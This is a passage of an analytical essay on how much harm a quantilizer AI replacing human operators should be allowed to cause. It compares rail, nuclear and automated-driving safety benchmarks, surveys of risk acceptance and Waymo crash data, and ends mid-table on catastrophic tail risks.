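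If a quantilizer replaces the human operators, the harm from their role can be up to M times what it was, so the guarantee alone ensures equivalence only when M = 1. But actual harm can be well below that limit, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would also satisfy GAMAB if the operator could show that high-scoring actions are no more harmful than others.

The word "overall" lets designers make up for a weakness in one device with a stronger device elsewhere or stricter maintenance. But STRMTG does not let them offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. In the standard case, accidents with fewer than ten deaths cause about 26% of expected deaths. An operator who eliminated them all could let larger accidents become 35% more frequent without raising the expected deaths per year. If accidents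 with ten or more deaths count as collective, the French guide rules out this exchange.

Designers also may not take credit for the safety gained when people switch from cars to a new tram line. Road travel is so much more dangerous that almost any tram would pass if this counted, and STRMTG expects that future systems would then become less safe. An AI developer would be making the same argument if it claimed credit for drawing users away from a more dangerous service.

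French engineers rarely reduce the comparison to one number. STRMTG accepts evidence that a design follows recognized good practice, a comparison with a system already in service, or an explicit analysis of each potential accident. It considers a purely numerical case unsuitable for a whole system because too many factors interact. An innovation with no comparable predecessor must be analyzed explicitly against a safety objective set in advance. A regulator could put an AI controller in this category. M = 1 would then be a natural objective, but it would not follow automatically.

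### A small share of the lowest death rate

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), lets a new technical system add only a small share of the lowest natural death rate in the population. The usual derivation uses the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15, roughly 2 in 10,000 a year, and assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. Each system may therefore add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

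The rule is strict because it starts from the death rate of the safest age group. A limit based on the death rate of 80-year-olds would be far higher. The division by 20 is a convention, and a different divisor would change the limit in proportion. If twenty systems each imposed the maximum allowed risk, their combined risk would equal the death rate the rule starts from.

Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, describes MEM as a limit on the risk to an individual, for use when engineers must estimate a risk explicitly. A draft of the European rail safety standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), presents ALARP, GAME and MEM together in an informative annex, which offers guidance but makes none of them compulsory.

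The limit equals the British benchmark for new nuclear stations, so in the standard case it also gives an M of about 13 for the average resident and 1.3 for the most exposed.

### A thousandth of the risk from other accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an advisory committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical safety goals. A 2025 history, NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes several early proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted to avoid significantly increasing anyone's yearly risk of death, which it took to mean at most 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, based on the routine risks that people accept.

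The Commission's 1986 policy was much stricter. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these goals at 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. These figures imply a background risk of 1 in 2,000 a year for accidental death and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

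The Commission justified 0.1% as low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a larger share would not necessarily be a significant extra risk. The goal is therefore clearly low enough, but it may be well below the level at which a risk becomes intolerable.

In the standard case, the goal for prompt deaths allows an M of 0.67 if all 10,000 residents live within a mile of the site, and 0.067 if only the most exposed residents do. If the same number of people died of cancer instead, the average resident's M would be 2.7, because cancer is a more common cause of death and 0.1% of cancer deaths is therefore a larger number.

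The NRC does not use the goals as licensing limits. It uses them mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough for reactors in general, because estimates for a single plant are too uncertain. Turning the goals into an engineering limit also proved difficult. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and in 1989 the staff proposed to define this as a release that could cause an early death outside the plant. By 1993 they had concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop work on it. For example, the human operators in the standard case cause a fatal accident once in 1,000 years, so a limit of once in a million years would allow an M of only 0.001.

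### Replacing a risk and adding one

GAMAB applies most naturally when a new system takes over from an old one. MEM and the American goals cover risks that come on top of whatever else might kill a person. Confusing these situations can change the answer a great deal. Let B be a resident's yearly risk from the human operators. If a quantilizer replaces them, the most that risk can become is

M × B.

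If the operators keep working and a quantilizer runs an identical second site next door, the resident's risk can reach

B + M × B = (1 + M) × B.

At M = 1, replacing the operators leaves the risk unchanged, while adding the second site doubles it. Some systems do both, as when an automated car takes over a commute and its owner also starts making extra trips.

When a quantilizer replaces people, a regulator applying a limit on added risk has to decide whether to count the site's whole risk, M × B, or only the increase, (M − 1) × B. The table shows both for the average resident.

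| Rule | Permitted yearly risk | Largest M if the whole risk counts | Largest M if only the increase counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | same as under human operators | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 | 13 | 14 |
| US goal for prompt deaths | 5 in 10 million | 0.67 | 1.7 |

The choice between counting the whole risk and counting only the increase barely affects MEM, but under the American goal it determines whether a quantilizer may be more selective than imitation. The Commission's wording supports counting the whole risk, because the goal covers all of a plant's accidents, regardless of what the plant replaced. Counting only the increase would also let an operator claim a new allowance with every upgrade, and after ten such upgrades the average resident's risk would be 7.7 times the human baseline.

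### A multiple of the role's harm or a share of all harm

The human operators expose the average resident to a risk equal to about 0.15% of the background risk of accidental death implied by the American goals. A quantilizer with an M of 10 could raise that resident's total risk of accidental death by about 1.3%. A developer can therefore describe the same system as causing "ten times human harm" or "1.3% more accidental death", whichever suits its case.

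The two measures permit very different levels of risk when the baseline changes. The table applies each rule to the standard site, and to the office job and the dangerous chemical plant from the discussion of individual risk. It counts the whole risk.

| Yearly baseline risk | GAMAB | Minimum endogenous mortality | US goal for prompt deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion (office job) | 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
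| 7.5 in 10 million (standard site, average resident) | 1 | 13 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10,000 (chemical plant) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

GAMAB gives the same M everywhere, so it would forbid doubling the office job's negligible risk but let a system at the chemical plant keep imposing a risk at the British limit. Limiting new risk to a share of the background risk avoids both results, but it allows a very large relative increase wherever people have made an activity very safe.

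MEM and the American goal differ by a factor of 20 because they take different shares of different background risks. MEM's share is 5%, which is 50 times the American 0.1%, but the American background is two and a half times as large as the German one of 2 in 10,000. MEM's share comes from an assumed number of systems and the American share from a judgment about what would give neighbors no cause for concern, so neither follows from the background it is applied to. The early American proposals, which also appealed to ordinary risks, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the same kind of reactor.

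Nuclear practice suggests a way to combine the two measures. Under NRC guidance proposed in 1997, if an existing reactor's estimated frequency of serious accidents is above a fixed guideline, its owner should propose only operating changes that reduce the frequency or leave it the same. A plant below the guideline has some room for increases. The average resident's risk at the standard site is already above the American goal, so a similar rule would allow an M of 1. This is more useful than 0.67, which no quantilizer can guarantee. For the office job, the rule would allow some increase instead of requiring M = 1.

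Limiting new risk to a share of the background risk also requires that a background rate exist. People die in accidents every day, but there is no ordinary yearly rate at which regions become uninhabitable. The NRC's goals cover only deaths. In 2000 its staff recommended against a numerical goal for contaminated land because they could not predict the consequences well enough, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident the Commission again chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a new policy. A limit set as a multiple of the harm humans cause in the same role can cover such losses, since the quantilizer's guarantee applies to any measure of harm that is never negative, but someone would still have to decide whether the human level was tolerable.

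### When the existing system is bad

The most obvious objection to GAMAB is that the old system may have been dangerous. If careless staff at one site cause ten times as much harm as staff at another, M = 1 permits an AI to cause ten times as much harm at the careless site. An operator planning to automate might also have a reason not to reduce the harm its staff cause first.

STRMTG does not let a new system qualify by matching an unsatisfactory one. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect, and STRMTG prefers one that entered service recently. Designers must also list every gap between the standards used for the reference system and current good practice, then close or justify each one. Two years would be a weak test at the standard site, where even at an M of 10 there is a 98% chance of going that long without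 a fatal accident. The good-practice requirement would do more to protect the residents.

A quantilizer's safety can be judged against a well-run human team instead of the distribution the system draws from. The permitted M is then the team's harm divided by the harm in the base distribution. If good practice would halve the harm at a careless site, a quantilizer trained on that site's records would be allowed an M of only 0.5, so its operator would have to improve the base distribution first.

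GAMAB has a different weakness when automation removes workers from danger, because the French decree refers to a single overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties. Suppose the standard site also kills 0.002 workers a year on average, and a quantilizer lets all the workers leave the site. If only the total number of deaths matters, the operator could raise the residents' expected deaths from 0.0075 to 0.0095 a year, an M of about 1.27. The residents would then face more risk because the workers face less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has a right to protection. Comparing each group separately would prevent this.

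### When the background changes

A rule tied to background risk tightens as life becomes safer. If the lowest natural death rate fell from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, MEM would allow each system a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, and the average resident's M would fall from 13 to 6.7, even though the quantilizer would be no more dangerous than before. One defence is that people reasonably expect more protection as their society becomes safer and richer, and that under a fixed limit, one source would account for a growing share of the remaining risk.

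That reply is less convincing when the background risk rises, because more deaths from other causes are no reason to let a power plant or an AI system kill more people. Suppose more drug overdoses raised the annual risk of accidental death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,500. A reactor could then impose a third more risk on its neighbors, and the M permitted in the standard case would rise from 0.67 to 0.89.

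Regulators have found practical ways to keep the target from changing. American guidance uses fixed figures for the 0.1% goals, so designers don't have to track each year's death statistics. For new French systems, STRMTG freezes the applicable standards when the project reaches a set stage of safety approval.

The NRC has also refused to turn every improvement into a new minimum. In 1990 it praised the nuclear industry's aim of designing reactors with less than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of core damage, a tenth of the NRC's own benchmark. But it declined to base new requirements on that aim. Making it compulsory would have given companies a reason to set weaker targets. The same concern applies to AI developers, who might avoid publishing good safety results if each one tightened the rule for their next system.

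### When systems multiply

Total harm can grow with the number of systems, even if each system is no worse than the one before it. A hundred copies of the standard site at M = 1 would cause about 0.75 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0075 at one site, and every copy would satisfy GAMAB. European rail law addresses this problem by setting safety targets for whole national railways. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the first targets were to reflect the existing performance of each country's railways, so that safety would not decline in any country.

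These targets include rates of death and serious injury per kilometer that trains travel, so the total may still rise with traffic. They also preserve old differences between countries, and one set allowed Slovenia about six times as much harm to bystanders per train-kilometer as the Czech Republic. The American committee that drafted the first nuclear goals similarly proposed limits per unit of electricity. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and set the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power at 10, the bottom of that range. Using the low end of such an uncertain estimate helps protect the public from a limit set too high because the baseline was overestimated.

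Letting total harm grow with output is reasonable if each new site brings a new benefit and exposes different people, but less so if every system exposes the same people. MEM's division by 20 is meant to address this problem. If a person depended on 100 AI systems, dividing the allowed risk equally would limit each system to a risk of 2 in a million a year, and the average resident's M would fall from 13 to 2.7.

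The risk from a single system can also grow if each replacement is compared only with its predecessor. If a regulator let each new system cause 10% more harm than the one before it, the 25th replacement could cause nearly 11 times as much as the original. GAMAB forbids even the first 10% increase, but a developer could produce a similar rise by training each quantilizer's base distribution on the behavior of the previous one. With q = 0.5, each generation could cause twice as much harm as the last (M = 2), and the fourth could cause 16 times as much as the original human operators. AI policy has a similar problem when developers compare new models with those already on the market. For quantilizers, the regulator can prevent this drift by comparing every generation with the original human operators, or with a safer reference if good practice has since improved.

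## Whether tolerance of human harm carries over to machines

Comparing every new system with the original human operators is fair only if the harm those operators caused is a suitable standard for a machine. A multiplier above 1 goes further and lets the machine cause more harm than the people it replaces. The most natural argument for this has four steps:

1. Society tolerates the harm that people ordinarily cause in a role.
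2. It does so because the harm is small compared with the benefit of the work.
3. It makes no difference in itself whether a person or a machine causes the harm.
4. So a machine that causes somewhat more harm is tolerable too, provided its benefits are larger.

Automated driving is the best test of this argument because legislators have set a legal benchmark for it based on human drivers, and researchers have measured how machines compare with them.

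### What accident records reveal

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who later proposed an upper bound for reactor risk, tried to find out how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. His 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* treats accident statistics as a record of society's choices, a method called revealed preference. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns that last long enough to guide later decisions. He estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit in dollars for a range of activities and plotted one against the other. The plot suggested that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones, and that the accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.

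If such a relationship also held for machines, it would give a formula for the multiplier:

largest M = (benefit of the machine's work / benefit of the human work)^k,

where k is 3 on Starr's estimate. A machine whose work was worth 26% more could then cause twice as much harm.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different values of k. Starr had found that miners' accident rates rose with the cube of their wages. But miners would earn a basic wage even if the work were safe, about $2 an hour in 1967. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted this wage, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and had placed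 that point arbitrarily. Without that point, k was about 6.

| Value of k | Basis | Extra benefit that would justify M = 2 | Extra benefit that would justify M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miners' extra pay for danger | 100% | 900% |
| 1.8 | Voluntary activities, refitted | 47% | 259% |
| 3 | Starr's estimate | 26% | 115% |
| 6 | Involuntary activities, without natural hazards | 12% | 47% |

The factor of 1,000 is just as unreliable. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so the ratio between them depends on where one measures it. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control affect what people accept, but thought that any number drawn from these data was speculative.

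Even taken at face value, the relationship gives little support to a large M. Suppose the human operators' work at the standard site is worth £1 million a year, and each halving of q adds £100,000, as before. At M = 2, the benefit is only 10% larger, which isn't enough for any row of the table. No M above 1 passes at any of the four values of k, because the ceiling on harm doubles with every halving of q while the benefit grows by a fixed amount. If harm must stay in proportion to benefit (k = 1), M can exceed 1 only if the human operators' work is worth less than about £144,000 a year, which is very little for a site that could kill 1,000 people.

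An appeal to what society already tolerates has to keep roughly the existing balance of harm and benefit, which keeps M at 1. A defender of the argument could instead weigh only the extra harm against the extra benefit. At M = 2, the quantilizer adds at most £15,000 of harm and £100,000 of value, which seems worthwhile. But that is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it would give the same answer if nobody had ever tolerated human harm.

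### Putting up with a risk and endorsing it

Revealed preference also assumes that people have chosen the risks they live with. But people can tolerate traffic deaths without accepting the number as right. Otway and Cohen point out that people act on the risks they perceive, which accident records don't measure, and often on poor information. Car travel in the United States grew about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold. People may have driven more because they could afford cars, whatever they thought of the danger.

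An alternative is to ask people what risks they accept. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies. One group judged the risk of each, and the other judged its benefit. Both groups then said whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be. Participants generally considered current risks too high. Perceived risks had little systematic relationship to perceived benefits, which fits poorly with the idea that society has already traded one off against the other. The levels of risk that participants called acceptable rose only modestly with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

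Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The share of judgments that an activity should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26% in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit had also disappeared.

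The reciprocal of "how many times safer" is the M that participants would have allowed, relative to the risk they believed existed. Each pair of figures below has one from participants who judged risks first and one from those who judged benefits first.

| Activity | Times safer it would have to be | Implied M |
|---|---|---|
| Police work | 12.4 and 14.7 | 0.08 and 0.07 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 and 4.7 | 0.13 and 0.21 |
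| Surgery | 3.4 and 2.6 | 0.29 and 0.38 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 and 2.7 | 0.40 and 0.37 |
| Handguns | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 and 0.8 | 1.4 and 1.3 |

These figures are too erratic to set a multiplier. Participants rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but wanted almost no change in their risk, yet they wanted skiing to be about 7 to 12 times safer. The groups were also small, with 33 and 42 members. The answers on motor vehicles are still relevant, because nearly all driving in 2013 was done by humans. People who want human driving to be five to eight times safer haven't accepted its present harm as a standard for machines.

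### Responsibility and punishment

The most disputed step is the claim that the source of harm doesn't matter. One difference is that a careless driver who kills someone can lose their license or go to prison, but nobody can punish a machine.

Fear of punishment makes people more careful, so the human baseline for deaths is low partly because of the law. A machine trained on careful behavior can learn that care without fearing punishment, but its developer still needs a reason to keep it safe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides one by making a company responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the vehicle's driving.

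The other part concerns blame. Most fatal human errors are unplanned lapses. A developer who sets q at 0.1 deliberately accepts, in advance and in writing, up to ten times the human rate of harm. That developer is more like an employer who knowingly halves the number of trained staff than an operator who misreads a gauge, and courts and the public usually judge the employer more harshly. So the tolerance that people extend to honest mistakes doesn't obviously cover a chosen M of 10, even if each of the machine's errors looks like one a person might make.

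### Consent

People accept large risks that they choose themselves, but HSE says they want the risks others impose on them to be very low by comparison. According to HSE, someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it each year. That is a hundred times the highest risk HSE would let an industrial plant impose on a neighbor.

Consent affects M mainly when a machine takes over a risk that someone used to control. The residents near the standard site didn't choose to have human operators endanger them, so replacing the operators makes the risk no less voluntary. The same goes for a pedestrian, who consents to neither human nor automated cars. But a patient who picked a particular surgeon and gets a machine instead has lost a choice, and so has a driver who can no longer slow down in the rain. If Starr's factor of 1,000 applied in full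 to such a loss, M would be 0.001, but nobody has good evidence for a factor of that size.

### One mistake in many copies

Machines that run the same software can all make the same error, whereas human errors are mostly independent. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered the same construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

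Shared errors can make disasters far more likely without changing average harm. Suppose 100 sites each have a fatal accident once in 1,000 years. If the accidents are independent, ten sites will practically never have one in the same year. If all 100 sites depend on the same program, a single flaw may cause an accident at every site in the same year, once in 1,000 years. The expected number of accidents is 0.1 a year in both cases, so M is 1 for average harm but enormous for simultaneous accidents.

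A quantilizer has some protection against this because it chooses at random. In a situation where one person in 1,000 would do something dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it with a probability of at most 1 in 100. If 100 copies face that situation and choose independently, on average at most one makes the mistake, whereas 100 copies of a maximizer would all make it or all avoid it. The protection fails if the copies share the same wrong model of human behavior. If that model gives the dangerous action a probability of one half, about half the copies may take it even with no selection (q = 1).

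One repair to identical software can also fix every copy, while each new human driver has to learn the same lessons again, but the repair may not work. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to restrictions and corrective changes at Waymo, which gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the regulator's reason for acting again: "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Tolerating a risk depends on confidence that someone is controlling it, and a failed repair weakens that confidence. The ban was therefore reasonable even though nobody had been hurt, especially as a whole crew may be working inside a construction closure.

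### Who benefits and who decides

A machine may also change who benefits from a risk. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living below it for the benefit of others farther away. It concludes that society can settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law, as it does with other large transfers of benefits and costs.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar point when they accuse AI companies of setting their own risk thresholds. They note that Starr himself thought technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk. On that view, a developer can tell the public what M a given q produces and what the extra selectivity is worth, but shouldn't pick M.

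They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably. This is a good reason to study a machine's failures directly, but the human rate still matters, because the choice is often between a person and a machine for the same job. The objection is also weaker for an exact quantilizer, which can take only actions that people sometimes take. Each of its mistakes is one a person might make, though it may make them more often and in sequences that no person would produce.

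### The reply that a death is a death

Someone killed by a machine loses as much as someone killed by a careless driver. Anyone who insists that machines be much safer than people therefore has to explain why the additional people harmed by human drivers in the meantime count for less. Suppose an automated car would halve serious crashes, but a regulator keeps it off the road until it can cut them by 80%. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, every billion miles people drive during the delay would include about 105 crashes that the rejected car would have avoided.

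The reply is strong and helps sort the objections. Shared errors and weaker incentives matter because they may cause more deaths, so the regulator should include those deaths in the estimate of harm. Lowering M as well would count them twice. Blame and consent, by contrast, can justify a stricter standard only if people are willing to accept more deaths to have it. Most people would probably accept some, for example to avoid a system that shifts danger from passengers who chose it to pedestrians who did not.

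But the reply supports an M no higher than 1. If all deaths count equally, only the extra benefit can justify the additional deaths at M = 2.

### The human benchmark in law

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that the state should license such systems only if they promise less harm than human driving. Engineers now call this criterion "positive risk balance". It requires M to be below 1, measured against all human driving, including that of drunk and exhausted drivers.

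The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act gives no number, so the permitted risk will depend on how the statement describes a careful and competent driver. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

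The difference between the two benchmarks can be large. If a share f of all harm comes from careless driving that makes up a share t of all miles, careful drivers cause harm at

(1 − f) / (1 − t)

times the average rate. Suppose that careless driving accounts for 5% of miles and half of the harm. Careful drivers then cause about 0.53 times the average harm, so a machine that just matches them has an M of 0.53 against the average. For a quantilizer, a regulator who followed the British wording would take the careless behavior out of the base distribution first.

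Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in a 2022 book also called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that positive risk balance is not sufficient, because a better average could hide an increase in pedestrian deaths. A better average also wouldn't excuse a car that ran a red light and hit someone, just as years of safe driving wouldn't excuse a human driver who did the same. He wants developers to meet further conditions, such as avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Each condition amounts to a separate limit on M for a particular group or kind of error. Such a limit would have caught the construction closures, which did not show up in crash rates.

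### What the crash comparisons found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while companies with automated cars have to report even minor ones. So, from the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 reported crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

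TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the first 56.7 million miles, dividing crashes into eleven types.

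| Outcome | Source | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police would normally hear of it | IIHS | 4.06 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 1.61 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The injury comparison depends partly on Waymo's assumption that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, M would be about 0.26 instead of 0.18, which is still a large improvement. IIHS found a similar improvement, with 81% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could put that M anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.15.

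M also varies by kind of crash, which a single value doesn't show. It was about 0.04 for intersection collisions that injured someone but 0.52 for rear-end collisions, possibly because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind. Koopman's concern about vulnerable people doesn't seem to apply here, because injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

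The comparisons leave out freeways because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. A low M on city streets therefore doesn't address the Californian ban, which concerned a setting and a kind of error that the published numbers don't cover. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raised a related problem with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a somewhat different machine drove the older miles. Both studies also compare Waymo with all human drivers. If careful drivers cause 0.53 times the average harm, comparing Waymo with them raises M for injuries from 0.18 to about 0.34, which would still satisfy the British standard.

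Some critics think even a careful driver is the wrong comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that crash counts ignore cars that block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes, and that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. Even if the empty driving made each trip 15% longer, M for injuries would rise only to about 0.2 per trip. The choice of benchmark matters much more. Streetsblog cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transit riders, so a self-driving car would need an M of about 0.1 against human drivers to be as safe as a bus or train.

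### How much safer people want automated cars to be

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu ran the best-known survey on this question, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, some about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones, and recorded how many people accepted each level. They then compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted from each kind of car. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, an M of 0.2 to 0.25. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk, an M of 0.01.

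In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identified two biases behind such demands. People trust an algorithm less than a person who performs equally well, and most drivers think they are better than average. The demands proved hard to change. Reimer expects the standard to rise as robotaxis spread, and told Sataua that they have "gotta be magnitudes safer" to expand.

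Waymo's figures for injuries and serious injuries on city streets already meet the standard of four to five times as safe, but not the standard of a hundred times as safe. Part of the demand for greater safety may be unrelated to automation, because Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants also wanted ordinary motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. Liu and colleagues' design better isolates attitudes to automation because it compares self-driving and human-driven cars at equal levels of acceptance.

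### Good reasons and bias

Drivers who rate themselves safer than average may be right. If 5% of driving causes half of the harm, the other 95% causes, on average, 0.53 times as much harm as driving overall. A driver at that level would make the roads more dangerous by switching to a car with an M of 0.8. Overconfidence can explain why nearly everyone, including the people who cause most of the crashes, asks for a large safety margin, but some margin is rational for most drivers.

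Uncertainty is another good reason to tolerate less harm from machines. If a new system's true M could be three times the estimate, the estimate must be 0.33 or lower to be confident that M is at most 1, and showing more than that requires an enormous number of miles. This reason weakens as evidence accumulates. If people disliked algorithms just as much after hundreds of millions of safe miles, their dislike would look much more like bias.

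None of these considerations justifies simply copying the survey figures to other settings. The neighbors of the standard site never controlled the plant, so their own skill is irrelevant. Their good reasons for a stricter standard are shared errors and uncertainty about the machine, and a regulator can estimate both. Still, the figures show what it would take for a quantilizer to satisfy such demands. With q = 0.1, it can guarantee an M below 10 only if a filter first removes some of the harm from the human distribution. (The calculation assumes that the filter removes few actions.)

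| Standard | Permitted M | Human harm that the filter must remove at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | below 1 | more than 90% |
| Careful and competent people, if they cause 0.53 times the average harm | 0.53 | 95% |
| Liu and colleagues, tolerable | 0.2 to 0.25 | 97.5% to 98% |
| Liu and colleagues, half of respondents' hope | 0.01 | 99.9% |

A filter that catches 90% of the harm has to recognize nearly all the dangerous actions in advance, and the quantilizer was meant to make that unnecessary. With a larger q, the filter would not need to catch as much of the harm.

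### Tasks that no human can do

Requiring an AI to be five times safer than a person has no meaning if no person can do the job. Nobody can adjust the magnets of a fusion reactor thousands of times a second, so there is no human accident rate to multiply. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that Starr and other early writers on risk didn't compare technology with human error, because people could not have done the work of the systems those writers studied. For such tasks a regulator needs a fixed limit on risk or a comparison with existing equipment. French rail engineers similarly need a safety objective set in advance when a new system has no predecessor. The good reasons for strictness still apply, but they would lower the fixed limit rather than the multiplier M. A quantilizer built on human behavior couldn't do these tasks anyway.

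Many jobs fall in between, because people could make each decision but not nearly as many. If an AI system at the standard site made 10 million decisions a year instead of 10,000, each as safe as a human one, M would be 1 per decision, but the site would have 7.5 expected deaths a year instead of 0.0075. The average resident's risk would be 7.5 in 10,000, more than seven times the British limit for the public. Nobody has tolerated that much harm from the human operators, so the tolerance shown to them can't justify it. The regulator would have to apply M to the yearly harm of the whole role, and the system could then make 1,000 times as many decisions only if each was 1,000 times as safe.

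## Rare outcomes of extreme severity

Suppose a quantilizer with M = 100 takes over the routine decisions at a biology laboratory. The human staff break about £10 worth of glassware a week, and once in a million years one of their mistakes would release a pathogen that killed most of humanity. If the quantilizer caused 100 times as much of each harm, the most its bound allows, breakages would cost £1,000 a week, so the manager would notice within a month and make the system less selective. A release would happen once in 10,000 years, which is a 1 in 1,000 chance over a decade, and nobody would notice the increased risk until a release happened.

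The multiplier is the same for both harms, but people can measure and correct only the breakages. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it assumes that someone will keep reviewing and reducing it. Nobody can review a disaster that leaves no survivors, so M has to be right in advance.

### How the tail enters the average

The operators of the standard site can kill at most 1,000 people. To study extreme outcomes, we can extend their curve, F(N) = 0.001/N, from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. An accident that kills everyone then has a frequency of 1.25 in 10 trillion a year. Expected deaths roughly triple, from 0.0075 to 0.023 a year.

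The increase is modest because each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same amount, about 0.0023 deaths a year. Accidents that kill between 100 million and a billion people contribute no more than those that kill between 100 and 1,000. The contributions are equal because of the slope of the human curve, and the table shows what happens if F(N) is 0.001/N^b instead.

| Slope of the human curve (b) | Expected deaths per year, up to 1,000 killed | Expected deaths per year, up to 8 billion killed | Share from the accident that kills everyone |
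|---|---|---|---|
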